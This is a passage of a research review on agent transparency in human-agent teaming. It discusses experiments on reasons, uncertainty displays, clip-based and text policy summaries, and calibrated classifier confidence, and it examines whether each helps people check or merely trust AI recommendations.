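In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, they chose between an agent's recommended plan and its second-best plan. In three of the eight missions, the recommended plan was the wrong one because of outside information, such as a message about the commander's intentions. Each participant used three displays: the plans alone, the plans with reasons, and the plans with reasons and projections that included uncertainty.

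Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information. They took no longer to respond and reported no more workload, whereas earlier research had found that such gains required more time and effort. Bhaskara's review reports that when the recommended plan was right, adding reasons raised participants' acceptance of it by 11 points, to 87% of decisions. Adding uncertainty as well raised acceptance only to 89%, which was not a significant further gain, so most of the increase seems to have come from the reasons.

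But someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 100% on that measure and chosen the wrong plan in three missions out of eight. More importantly, Chen and colleagues report that participants were also best at rejecting wrong recommendations when they saw the fullest display.

The task suggests why reasons can help where a confidence figure cannot. Suppose the agent recommends a vehicle because it is fast, but a message has just told the operator that the commander wants a quiet approach. The reason shows her that the agent didn't account for noise, so she can choose the other plan. A confidence figure would not help her, because the agent doesn't have the message and would probably report high confidence in the wrong plan. Even a well-calibrated agent can't identify the missions in which the operator has information it lacks. Wang and colleagues' participants had no such private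 information, which may be why the percentage served them as well as the observations did.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar experiment in which every display gave reasons, some added projections, and the fullest also added uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. The delay matters little when planning a patrol, but a pilot with ice on the wings may not have the extra seconds.

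Results for trust are less consistent. Trust rose with the fullest display in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises two studies based on the model, found that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further. This disagreement is not very troubling, because showing uncertainty can reasonably raise trust by reassuring people that the agent knows its limits, or lower it by alerting them to limits they hadn't noticed.

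### Checking the advice or being persuaded by it

These experiments support the view that people use reasons to check a recommendation. A less hopeful view is that a reason just makes a recommendation sound better, so people accept it more often whether or not it is right.

Average accuracy is a poor way to tell whether an agent's reasons help an operator check its plans or merely persuade her to accept them. Suppose the agent's plan is right in five missions out of eight, and without reasons the operator accepts 70% of the right plans and 30% of the wrong ones. She decides correctly 70% of the time. If reasons merely persuade her, she might accept 85% of the right plans and 45% of the wrong ones, which still raises her accuracy to about 74%. If she uses the reasons to check the plans, she might accept 85% of the right ones and only 15% of the wrong ones, which raises her accuracy to 85%.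 Her accuracy improves in both cases, but she accepts fewer of the wrong plans only when she uses the reasons to check.

By this standard, the scout robot's explanations and the mission planner's reasons both helped people check. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found a less reliable benefit. Participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. The agent gave no reason, a short reason such as "dense fog ahead", or the short reason with the age of the information, such as "1 hour". As Chen and colleagues describe the first experiment, the short reason reduced complacency, the tendency to accept the agent's suggestions without checking, and people chose better routes. When the agent added the age of the information, complacency and performance returned to about the level seen with no reason.

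The age was presumably included because old information deserves less weight. But a participant who reads "1 hour" has to decide whether the fog has cleared, with nothing on the screen to help her. She may then check less despite having more information, either because she gives up and accepts the suggestion or because she takes the extra detail as a sign that the agent has been thorough.

Participants also reported more trust in the two conditions where they were more complacent, so a researcher who had measured only trust would have recommended the worst displays.

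In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave people information about both routes. The agent's reasons then did little to help anyone, and they hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. This fits the idea that reasons are most useful when they supply something the person lacks. When people can compare the routes themselves, they may mainly use the agent's reasons as an excuse not to do so.

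The most recent evidence is mixed too. Verhagen's dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), distinguishes transparency (disclosing what an agent is doing) from explainability (clarifying why). A rescue robot is transparent if it reports that it will search the kitchen next, and explainable if it adds that it heard a voice there.

In one of his experiments, first published with colleagues in 2022, 72 people carried out simulated searches with a robot that was silent, transparent or explainable, or that adapted its messages to time pressure and relevance. People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and there was no evidence that explanations added to their workload. Explanations also made them rely on it more. When the task required close cooperation, only the explainable robot gave people better awareness of the situation than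 the silent one.

People's better awareness suggests that the robot's reasons informed them, but the increase in reliance could have come from persuasion. When the task required closer cooperation, people did more of the rescuing themselves, but only if the robot gave no explanations. This is somewhat concerning because, although the reasons may have helped people divide the work sensibly, a robot that explained itself may instead have seemed to need less help.

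Verhagen suggests questions that would help separate these possibilities, such as which room the agent will search next and why. People who learned something from the reasons should answer correctly, but people who were only persuaded by them may not. Researchers could also check whether people notice when the robot's reasons are wrong. These tests matter more with language models, which can produce long, fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

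Reasons may also change how people see their role in a decision. In a later experiment on morally sensitive situations, Verhagen found that people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. They also preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. An operator who feels responsible has a motive to check a recommendation, but she still needs reasons she can check.

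## Showing people what an agent can and cannot do in general

When a robot reports its confidence or reasons, its operator learns about one decision. Before handing over any work, the operator may also want to know in general which jobs the robot does well, which it does badly and which it can't do at all. To convey this, researchers have mainly either shown people short clips of the robot at work or described its abilities in sentences.

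Most of this research uses agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every situation, but no description of the agent's strengths and weaknesses. Many of these agents also store a *Q-value* for every action in every situation, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Software can use Q-values to choose which moments to show a person.

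### Clips of the moments when most is at stake

Watching an agent play whole games is slow, and much of what it does is routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented a program that looks for the moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores each moment as

importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value.

Suppose Pac-Man is next to a ghost, and the best move is worth 900 future points and the worst 300. The importance of that moment is the difference, 600. In an empty corridor, where the best and worst moves are worth 900 and 880, the importance is only 20. The program runs 50 games, keeps the five most important moments and shows each as a 40-step clip.

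Amir and Amir tested the clips with three versions of an agent that played Mrs. Pacman. The versions had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of two versions side by side and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a ten-cent bonus for picking the better one. The clips came from HIGHLIGHTS, from random points in the agent's games, or from the first moments it encountered.

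People chose the better version more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, with an odds ratio of 2.4. For example, if they were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds ratio for HIGHLIGHTS against clips of the opening moments was 12, partly because the opening clips misled viewers. The strongest version took more risks early on than the weakest, and some viewers comparing the two expected the strongest to die first.

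A second experiment, with 48 people, added a variant that avoids showing several similar moments. The variant beat the basic program only in the hardest comparison, between the versions of the agent trained for 200 and 400 games. Viewers often explained that they had seen the weaker version get eaten.

Viewers' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they chose. When the first group compared the 400-game and 2,000-game versions, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what the clips leave out, so they may think a short summary is sufficient when it isn't.

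Choosing an agent to earn a small bonus is closer to real reliance than filling in a trust questionnaire. However, participants had to pick one of the two agents, so they could choose well without knowing whether either was good enough to use. The researchers also hid the agents' average scores, and a sentence giving those scores would have let participants rank the agents perfectly. Clips are more useful if they show something an average doesn't, such as where an agent is weak.

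Clips of important moments can also make two agents look similar when one is much better overall. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that this can happen when the agents act alike in the moments that matter most to both. It proposes showing clips of situations where the two agents would act differently. These may help someone choose between the agents, but not someone who has only one agent and wants to know what to use it for.

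### Three frogs with different weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020; preprint 2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether clips could convey an agent's particular strengths and weaknesses. They used a version of Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a road full of cars and then over a river by jumping on logs. Getting two frogs onto the lilypads completes a level, and the next level is faster. The player has three lives and loses one when a frog dies or after 100 moves without completing the level.

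They built three agents whose weaknesses they knew:

| Agent | How it differs | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Sees cars at a moderate distance | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from far away, so crosses the road too cautiously | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Had a huge penalty for drowning during training, so won't jump onto logs | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

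The counts cover 2,000 test games per agent. A user should learn from a good description that the high-vision agent is too slow on the road and that the fear-water agent can't cross the river. The two agents need different repairs, because one has badly adjusted vision and the other learned from the wrong penalty.

### Best, worst, rare and uncertain moments

Sequeira and Gervasio used several rules for choosing clips, based on data from 2,000 training games and the 2,000 test games:

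- *Best and worst moments.* The value of a situation is its highest Q-value. A best moment is one whose value is at least as high as that of every situation the agent has reached directly from it. A worst moment is one whose value is at least as low.
- *Certain and uncertain moments.* The software counts which actions the agent took in each situation and computes how evenly they are spread, from 0 for always the same action to 1 for all actions equally often. If the frog went up 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time, the score is 0.12. If it went up 70% of the time and in each other direction 10%, the score is 0.68.
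- *Frequent and rare situations.* The software counts how often the agent was in each situation.
- *Sequences.* The software looks for the most likely route from a worst moment to a best one, for instance from a dangerous spot on the road to a lilypad.

The uncertainty score is a little hard to interpret because training deliberately includes random moves. An "uncertain" situation may be one where the agent experimented a lot early in training but now does the same thing every time. Sequeira and Gervasio kept the training data to capture what had been hard to learn, but they took the clips only from test games.

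These rules gave 11 selections. Six used four clips of one kind, such as only the worst moments. Three combined two clips from each end of a scale, such as two frequent and two rare situations. One showed a single clip of each of the six kinds, and the last showed one sequence. Each clip lasted about five seconds, and a sequence could last up to about 20 seconds.

The analysis covered 77 of the 82 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person watched all three agents side by side for six of the selections. They then marked where each agent spent most time and where it needed more practice: the river, the middle strip of grass, the road or the bottom strip. They also rated whether the agent could reach advanced levels, whether it needed help to improve, and how confident they were in their answers. Sequeira and Gervasio asked them to judge the agents' ability beyond what the clips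 showed.

The instructions called the agents "players" and led viewers to think the agents were human. The experiment shows how people judge an unknown player from clips, but the results may not apply to how they judge a robot, because people may generalise more readily from a human's successes than from a machine's.

### Which clips misled viewers

The choice of clips significantly changed what people believed about all three agents, as measured by their ratings (*p* < .01). The effect was large for the optimized and high-vision agents and small for the fear-water agent.

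Sequeira and Gervasio checked which selections gave a *correct* impression by comparing viewers' ratings of the three agents with the agents' relative results. They used a distance that is 0 when the two patterns match and 1 when they are as different as possible.

| Clips shown | Distance from the truth: can reach advanced levels | Distance from the truth: needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
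| Worst moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain moments | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain moments | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Best and worst | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People shown the worst moments did badly on both questions, because those clips made all three agents look like failures. Those shown the mixed pairs did fairly well on both. From these and other results, Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that clips of only good or only bad behaviour can mislead people, and that a balance of the two works better.

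The case against showing only bad moments is stronger than the case against showing only good ones. Moments of certainty, which generally show what an agent has learned well, did as well as the mixed pairs in this comparison. The main evidence against good moments comes from the high-vision agent. When Sequeira and Gervasio compared viewers' ratings of this agent with the level it reached, the distance was 0.95 for best moments and 0.48 for worst moments. Viewers presumably saw a frog arriving safely on a lilypad and didn't realise how slowly it usually got there.

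The distances also need some caution, because a single row of the table could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Frequent situations produced a perfect match on advanced levels but the worst match on needing help, although the same people watched the same clips and the two questions are nearly opposites. Each selection had only about 42 viewers, and the significance tests checked whether selections changed people's answers, not which selections made those answers more accurate.

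The selection with one clip of each kind gave poor impressions overall and the lowest confidence, even though it sounds like the fairest. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people, and that the three unflattering clips out of six led them to underestimate the agents. But half the clips in the mixed pairs were unflattering too, and those selections did better, so variety seems the likelier problem. A viewer who sees six kinds of moment once each can't tell which is typical.

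Viewers were most confident, and reasonably accurate, after seeing a single sequence in which an agent got out of trouble and reached a goal. The sequence may have been easier to follow than a series of unrelated moments.

### When the answer key is wrong

Sequeira and Gervasio report that every selection gave a poor impression of the fear-water agent. They suggest its behaviour was too limited for any rule to pick out distinct moments. This is plausible, but their scoring makes the result look worse than it was.

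For the practice question, they based the correct answer on the number of deaths in each part of the map. The fear-water agent never jumped, so it never died in the river, and by this measure it needs the least practice there. Yet they also write, correctly, that jumping onto logs is its greatest difficulty. A viewer who noticed this and ticked "river" would have moved the group's answers further from the official ones.

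The high-vision agent has a similar problem. About 70% of its lost lives came from running out of moves, and the measure leaves those out. A viewer who noticed that the agent spent too long on the road would have identified its main weakness, but the scoring gave no weight to it.

The direct comparison of ratings with results has another flaw. It treats viewers' ratings and the agent's results as two bell curves and measures the distance between them, from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves with no overlap. The fear-water agent lost all three lives in every game, so its results have no spread, while viewers' ratings always have some. Even when the two averages match, the distance is about 0.93 if the ratings are a hundred times as spread out as the results, and it approaches 1 as the spread of the results shrinks to zero. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the viewers from the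 reported distances for this agent, which are 0.98 or 0.99 under every selection.

There is still some evidence that people misread the agent. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, viewers thought it needed about the same amount of practice everywhere. They would have seen a frog stay on the near side of the river until a car hit it, which looks like poor road sense. The frog stayed there because it feared water, but viewers had to infer this from the fact that it didn't cross.

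### What a few clips cannot show

Clips of an agent's worst moments don't show how often they happen. Suppose one agent drowns in 1 game out of 100 and another drowns in half its games. Over 2,000 games, the first drowns 20 times and the second 1,000 times. A summary showing four drownings could look the same for both agents, even though the second drowns 50 times as often.

Random clips, by contrast, can leave out failures entirely. If an agent fails in 10% of games and a viewer sees clips from four random games, there is a 66% chance that the agent failed in none of them. For an agent that fails in 1% of games, the chance is 96%. A viewer needs the selected clips to see what a failure looks like and the failure rate to know how common failures are.

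Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should convey how likely each situation is. Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding overall performance figures and short descriptions of what each clip is meant to show. Their experiment did neither. Nobody told viewers that the clips were, for example, the four worst moments the software could find, so viewers couldn't allow for that. A follow-up test could show the same clips with and without a caption such as "these are rare failures, seen in 1 game out of 100."

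The rules also depend on the agent's own estimates, which are least reliable when the agent is bad. Amir and Amir note that a weak agent may fail to recognise situations that a person would consider important. In their first experiment, people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips to the other kinds only for the best-trained agent, and one explanation they offer is that the other agents' Q-values were less accurate. This is a problem because people choosing an agent most need help spotting a bad one.

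People also differ in how they generalise from examples. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, consider two ways they might do this. Someone who sees a car slow down for a pedestrian might infer that its goal is to avoid hitting people, and predict that it will slow down for a cyclist too. Someone else might simply expect it to do the same in scenes that look similar. Lage and colleagues found that people used different approaches in different contexts, and that choosing examples to suit the approach could improve their predictions. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, similarly criticised "one-size-fits-all" summaries and proposed personalised ones.

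### "Defeat the monster" in words

A written description can state a general rule, so the reader doesn't have to infer it from examples. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) presents software that produces rules of the form "if X holds, the agent can bring about Y." The software needs no information about the agent's inner workings.

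Verma and colleagues use the example of a simple game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent controls Link with keystrokes, but nobody could tell from a list of keystrokes whether the agent can defeat Ganon, because that depends on how well it plans. Verma and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's *actions*, such as pressing W, from its *capabilities*, such as defeating the monster.

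The software discovers the second kind as follows:

1. It gives the agent random tasks and records every state of the game that the agent passes through.
2. It translates each state into facts that a user would understand, such as "Ganon is alive" or "Link is next to Ganon." People supply this vocabulary in advance.
3. It removes steps in which none of these facts change. Turning to face another direction disappears, for example, because the vocabulary doesn't mention direction.
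4. It treats each remaining change as a possible capability. When Ganon disappears from the board, the facts that have changed become the effects of "defeat Ganon."
5. It replaces particular names with general terms, so "Ganon in cell 5" becomes "the monster in cell2."
6. It tests the conditions by setting the agent further tasks.

The last step works by elimination. For each fact, the rule could require it to be true, require it to be false, or not mention it. The software finds a task whose outcome would differ under two of these possibilities. To test whether the monster Ganon has to be alive, the software starts the agent next to a living Ganon and gives it the goal of reaching a state without him. The agent succeeds, which rules out the possibility that Ganon must already be defeated. Further tasks narrow down the remaining possibilities.

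The finished rule has four conditions: the player is in cell1, the monster is in cell2, the monster is not defeated, and the player is next to the monster. If all four hold, the agent can reach a state in which the monster is defeated, cell2 is empty, and the player is no longer next to a monster.

The rule leaves out that Link must face Ganon before striking. This is harmless as long as the agent can always turn around first. Verma and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can get between any two states that have the same description in the user's vocabulary. If Link could get stuck facing a wall, the agent couldn't always do what the rule describes.

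### Capabilities against keystrokes

To test whether such rules help people, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 participants on Mechanical Turk and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of six capabilities: going next to the monster, the key or the door, defeating the monster, picking up the key, and opening the door. The other group read what each key on the keyboard did. After exclusions, the groups had 43 and 41 people. (The paper mentions 23 exclusions, but the group sizes imply 24.)

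Everyone then answered five questions. For each one, participants saw starting and ending pictures of the game and chose the sequence that would get Link from the first to the second. The capability group chose between sequences of capabilities, and the keystroke group chose between sequences of keystrokes.

The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions (*p* < .05). Verma and colleagues state that it also gave more correct answers, but they show accuracy only in a chart, without a significance test. They conclude that the descriptions make it easier to analyse and predict the agent's behaviour.

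The keystroke group was a weak baseline. In the sample question, its options were strings of roughly a dozen keystrokes, and pressing a key sometimes only turned Link around, so participants had to track his position and direction step by step. The other group chose from short phrases like "go next to key." People would answer faster with those options even if they had learned nothing about the agent.

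Participants may not have needed the descriptions, because the rules of the game, which both groups had read, already explain that Link must defeat Ganon, get the key and enter the door. A better control group would read only these rules and then choose between the same plain phrases as the capability group. If the control group did as well, the benefit would come from the wording of the answers and not from the software's discoveries.

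The questions also tested only what the agent *can* do. Link had all six capabilities, so a participant who assumed it could do everything in the rules would have done well. A more revealing study would include an agent that can pick up the key but not open the door, and test whether people notice from its description that it will never escape.

A second test with the same 43 people gives better evidence of comprehension. They matched each capability's full description to one of eight short phrases:

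| Capability | Correct matches | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Go next to the monster | 100% | |
| Go next to the key | 100% | |
| Go next to the door | 91% | "Go next to wall" |
| Defeat the monster | 100% | |
| Pick up the key | 84% | "Break key" |
| Open the door | 100% | |

Most people therefore understood the descriptions, at least well enough to recognise a summary of them. But a person who wrongly thinks a robot will break a key will probably not send it to fetch one. Since people used their chosen phrases in the main questions, a mistake here could also carry over to their later answers.

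### When "can" means "sometimes"

Verma and colleagues assume that the agent and its world are completely predictable, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. They also assume that the agent can see everything relevant, and they acknowledge that partially observable settings need further work. The agents in their computer tests followed hand-written policies or searched for a plan.

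If the agent were unpredictable, the software might draw the wrong conclusion from a single test. For example, if the agent defeats the monster 80% of the time, one failure could eliminate the correct rule. A lucky success could also support a rule for something the agent rarely manages.

The reader would also need to know how likely the agent is to succeed, not just that it "can". If Link's escape takes four steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 66% of the time. A user who needs a 75% chance of success because failure would be serious should not rely on the agent, but reading that it "can" do each of the four steps would suggest the opposite. The software could instead report a success rate for the whole plan, as Thierauf and colleagues' robot did.

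Frogger is less predictable, since the logs appear at random intervals and the agents see only what is near them. Sequeira and Gervasio's method can handle this because it counts how often things happen. But viewers see only the clips, not the counts, so they can't tell whether a frog that lands safely on a log was skilful or lucky.

### Predicting an agent and relying on it

Both experiments test comprehension by asking people about an agent's behaviour. This is sensible because someone who understands an agent should have some idea of what it will do next.

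Most of an agent's behaviour is easy to predict. If an agent does the obvious thing in 90 situations out of 100 and makes a mistake in the other 10, a person who always predicts the obvious thing will score 90% without knowing any of the agent's weaknesses. But someone deciding whether to rely on the agent mainly needs to know about those 10 situations. A good prediction test should therefore include plenty of situations where the agent does something unexpected, and compare the answers of people who saw a summary of the agent's behaviour with those of people who didn't.

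What people are asked to predict also matters. In the participant studies for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people read text explanations of two simulated rescue agents, judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and chose the agent's next move "according to the explanation." That choice tests whether they understood the text. If the explanation is wrong, a person who understands it perfectly will predict the wrong move, so researchers should also check the answer against what the agent does.

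Someone who can predict exactly what an agent will do may still not know whether to rely on it. For example, they may know how a delivery robot will cross a car park but not whether it is worth sending. Participants in the Zelda game didn't have to make this kind of decision. They had nothing to lose, no alternative to the agent and no reason to work out its chance of success. There is also a wider dispute about whether such stand-in tasks predict real decisions.

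Some experiments come closer to measuring reliance. Amir and Amir's participants at least chose an agent and earned money if they chose well. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a 2018 study by Huang and colleagues that used two Pong-playing agents, one of which had trained for much longer. People saw moments from each agent's play when one action was much better than the others, then said whether they trusted the agent and whether they would take over from it in particular situations. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, the examples led to an appropriate level of trust. Asking when people would take over is a better guide to reliance than asking which keys the agent would press. The Frogger study could have measured reliance by letting people take control at the road or at the river, with a bonus for every frog that reached a lilypad.

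### Summaries written by language models

More recent work uses language models to turn records of an agent's behaviour into text. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared such text with video clips from the more varied version of HIGHLIGHTS. GPT-4 Turbo summarised an agent's behaviour from written logs of 50 games in which the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. One of the three agents could see well ahead and succeeded in 93% of games, another could see only nearby squares and succeeded in 77%, and the third moved at random and never succeeded.

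The analysis included 192 of the 200 people recruited. They watched two minutes of full games, then rated a text summary and a video summary of the same agent. Most of them (75.5%) thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

In a second task, each person saw either text or video summaries and had to choose the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. For the short-sighted agent, people who read text were significantly more confident than those who watched video summaries, but not significantly more accurate. Confidence was also a poor guide to what people had learned in the Pac-Man experiment.

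The matching task may have favoured video, because a person can match one video to another by noticing similar movements, whereas a reader first has to imagine what the description would look like. The text summaries did equally well, which is a respectable result under those conditions, but it doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that they "match or surpass" video.

Some people gave worrying reasons for preferring text. One participant noticed that the agent took odd turns in the video and wrote that the summary "explains why." GPT-4 Turbo had only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in its summary was a guess. Like the reasons robots gave their operators, a fluent explanation may persuade people without helping them check anything.

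Admoni and colleagues tested the summaries for false claims. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and compared their own notes with the text. On average, the summaries covered 81% of the students' points. The students' agreement with the summaries' points averaged 82%, with half credit for partial agreement. Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented claims were rare. One invented claim was that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which none of the students who assessed that agent had seen. The remaining 18% includes many points that were only partly right, but it is large enough that a user would want to check anything important. Newer language models may write more accurate summaries.

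The text can also omit the most important fact about an agent. Admoni and colleagues list three main points from the summary of the short-sighted agent: it moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns, it finds and uses keys efficiently, and it reacts only to nearby objects. These points are informative, but they leave out that the agent fails in nearly a quarter of its games. Its 77% success rate would probably tell a user more about whether to rely on it. A table of strengths and weaknesses, like those that researchers have tested for image classifiers, could include both the behaviors and the success rate.

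*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of this work and reports the same 75.5% preference, so the two papers are one piece of evidence about what people prefer.

Summaries become harder to design when several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of summary with a baseline in a study of 20 people, each of whom used both. The baseline was a separate diagram of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. With the new summaries, people correctly answered more questions about how the agents coordinated.

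The baseline can mislead even when every diagram is accurate. Suppose two rescue robots divide up three rooms. In 30% of missions, the first robot takes room 1 and the second takes room 2, and in another 30% they swap. In 20%, the first takes room 1 and the second takes room 3, and in the last 20% they swap. Each robot's most likely choice is room 1, at 50%. A person who reads the two diagrams would expect both robots to go there, which never happens. Comparing these two summaries is fairer than comparing keystrokes with capabilities, because both describe what the agents do. However, the sample was small and narrow, with 20 people whose average age was 22.6.

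Other researchers have continued this work without testing people. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, extended their measures to agents based on neural networks and added new ones, such as how much worse things could get if the agent chose badly. They evaluated these by computer on a simulated robot, a video game and a combat task. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) argues that human evaluation is difficult and prone to bias, and scores written explanations by how well they represent data from the agent. Such a score could detect the false claim about checking for walls, but it could not have revealed that 16% of Verma and colleagues' participants read an accurate description of picking up a key and thought that the agent would break the key.

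## Classifiers that report confidence, strengths and weaknesses

Classifiers suit research on competency reports well because each answer is right or wrong, so researchers can count how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Two experiments, from 2020 and 2025, used much the same task. Participants read a few facts about a stranger and guessed, with a classifier's help, whether the stranger's income was above a certain amount.

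### Guessing a stranger's income

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 people through Mechanical Turk to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each case, participants saw eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with the chance (out of ten) that a person with each attribute earned more than $50,000. They practised on 20 cases and then did 40 more, answering alone before choosing between their own answer and the classifier's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

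Zhang and colleagues varied three things, which made eight combinations with nine people in each:

- *Confidence.* Half the participants read how many times out of ten the classifier was correct on people similar to this one. The rest saw no confidence figure.
- *The classifier's answer.* Half saw the answer before choosing. The others had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it.
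- *Private information.* Half worked with a classifier that had no access to marital status, and Zhang and colleagues told them so.

The 40 cases came in equal numbers from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. This gave participants many more doubtful cases than a random sample would have and lowered the classifier's accuracy from its usual 84% to 75%. The confidence figures were well calibrated.

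People who saw no confidence figure chose the classifier's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the figure chose that answer much more often when confidence was above 80% and somewhat less often when it was below 60% (*p* < .001 for the difference in pattern). This held even for people who had to hand over the case without seeing the classifier's answer. Zhang and colleagues measured trust by what people did rather than by a questionnaire, and by that measure the confidence figure improved its calibration.

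Neither the confidence figure nor private information made a significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers people gave with the classifier's help. A comparison of two groups of 36 could easily miss a modest benefit, because it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But there is also good reason to expect little benefit here.

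### Ten cases and two people

Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the classifier 75%. Suppose the classifier reports 90% confidence in five cases out of ten and 60% in the other five, and both figures are well calibrated. On average, it gets 4.5 of the first five right and 3 of the second five, or 7.5 in all.

Ann and Ben each get 6.5 of the ten cases right on average when working alone. The cases that are hard for the classifier are also hard for Ann, so she is right 80% of the time when its confidence is high and 50% when it is low. For Ben, these percentages are reversed. Both use the confidence figure as its designers would hope, by accepting the classifier's answer when its confidence is 90% and relying on their own judgement when it is 60%.

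| Average number of correct answers | Five cases at 90% confidence | Five cases at 60% confidence | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Ann alone | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Ben alone | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Ann, using the confidence figure | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Ben, using the confidence figure | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |

Ben scores one point higher than the classifier. Ann does better than she would alone, but she would have done even better if she had ignored the confidence figure and accepted all ten answers. A report of low confidence helps only if the person has information about the flagged cases that the classifier lacks.

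Like Ann, Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the classifier at every level of confidence, though the gap was smaller in the doubtful cases. When two parties disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the party that is more accurate at a given level of confidence is right in most disagreements at that level. Participants would therefore have done best by switching to the classifier's answer whenever they disagreed with it. A low confidence figure gave them a reason to keep their own answer, but doing so usually cost them money.

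The private information, marital status, was meant to put participants in Ben's position, but it was of very little use. Although it was the most important attribute, training the classifier without it lowered accuracy only from 84% to 83%. An untrained person was unlikely to gain much more from knowing it.

### Knowing when you know better

Real teams sometimes resemble Ben's. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks, designed so that a human and an AI together could beat either one alone. The teams did so in every condition. Adding explanations brought no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues (2024) with identifying two sources of such gains: one side may have information that the other lacks, or may be better at using the information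 they share. Its own model also includes the correlation between human and AI errors, which separates Ann from Ben.

Ben still has to recognise the cases in which he is the better judge, and calibrated confidence may not be enough for that. Suppose the classifier reports a 70% chance of a high income for a group of people, but half of them really have a 90% chance and half a 50% chance. Someone who is more confident of a high income for the first half can improve on the classifier. If she is instead more confident about the second half, trusting a "high income" answer more when both she and the classifier are confident will mislead her. The classifier is perfectly calibrated in both situations. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves more generally that in some situations, a rational person who has only calibrated confidence to go on can never make the best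 decisions. She can if the chance of the outcome never falls when both confidence values rise, a property the paper calls alignment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 703 people and a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red, which was perfectly calibrated, and could change their guess. In the poorly aligned group, the software chose cards to mislead, tending to show fewer red ones when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied. Another group saw a fair sample, and a third saw a sample that exaggerated in the right direction.

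When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess than those in the poorly aligned group. The AI was equally well calibrated in all three groups, so the difference came from how well its confidence fitted what participants had seen. Adjusting the AI's confidence for participants' own confidence also helped the poorly aligned group, but only by about 2 points.

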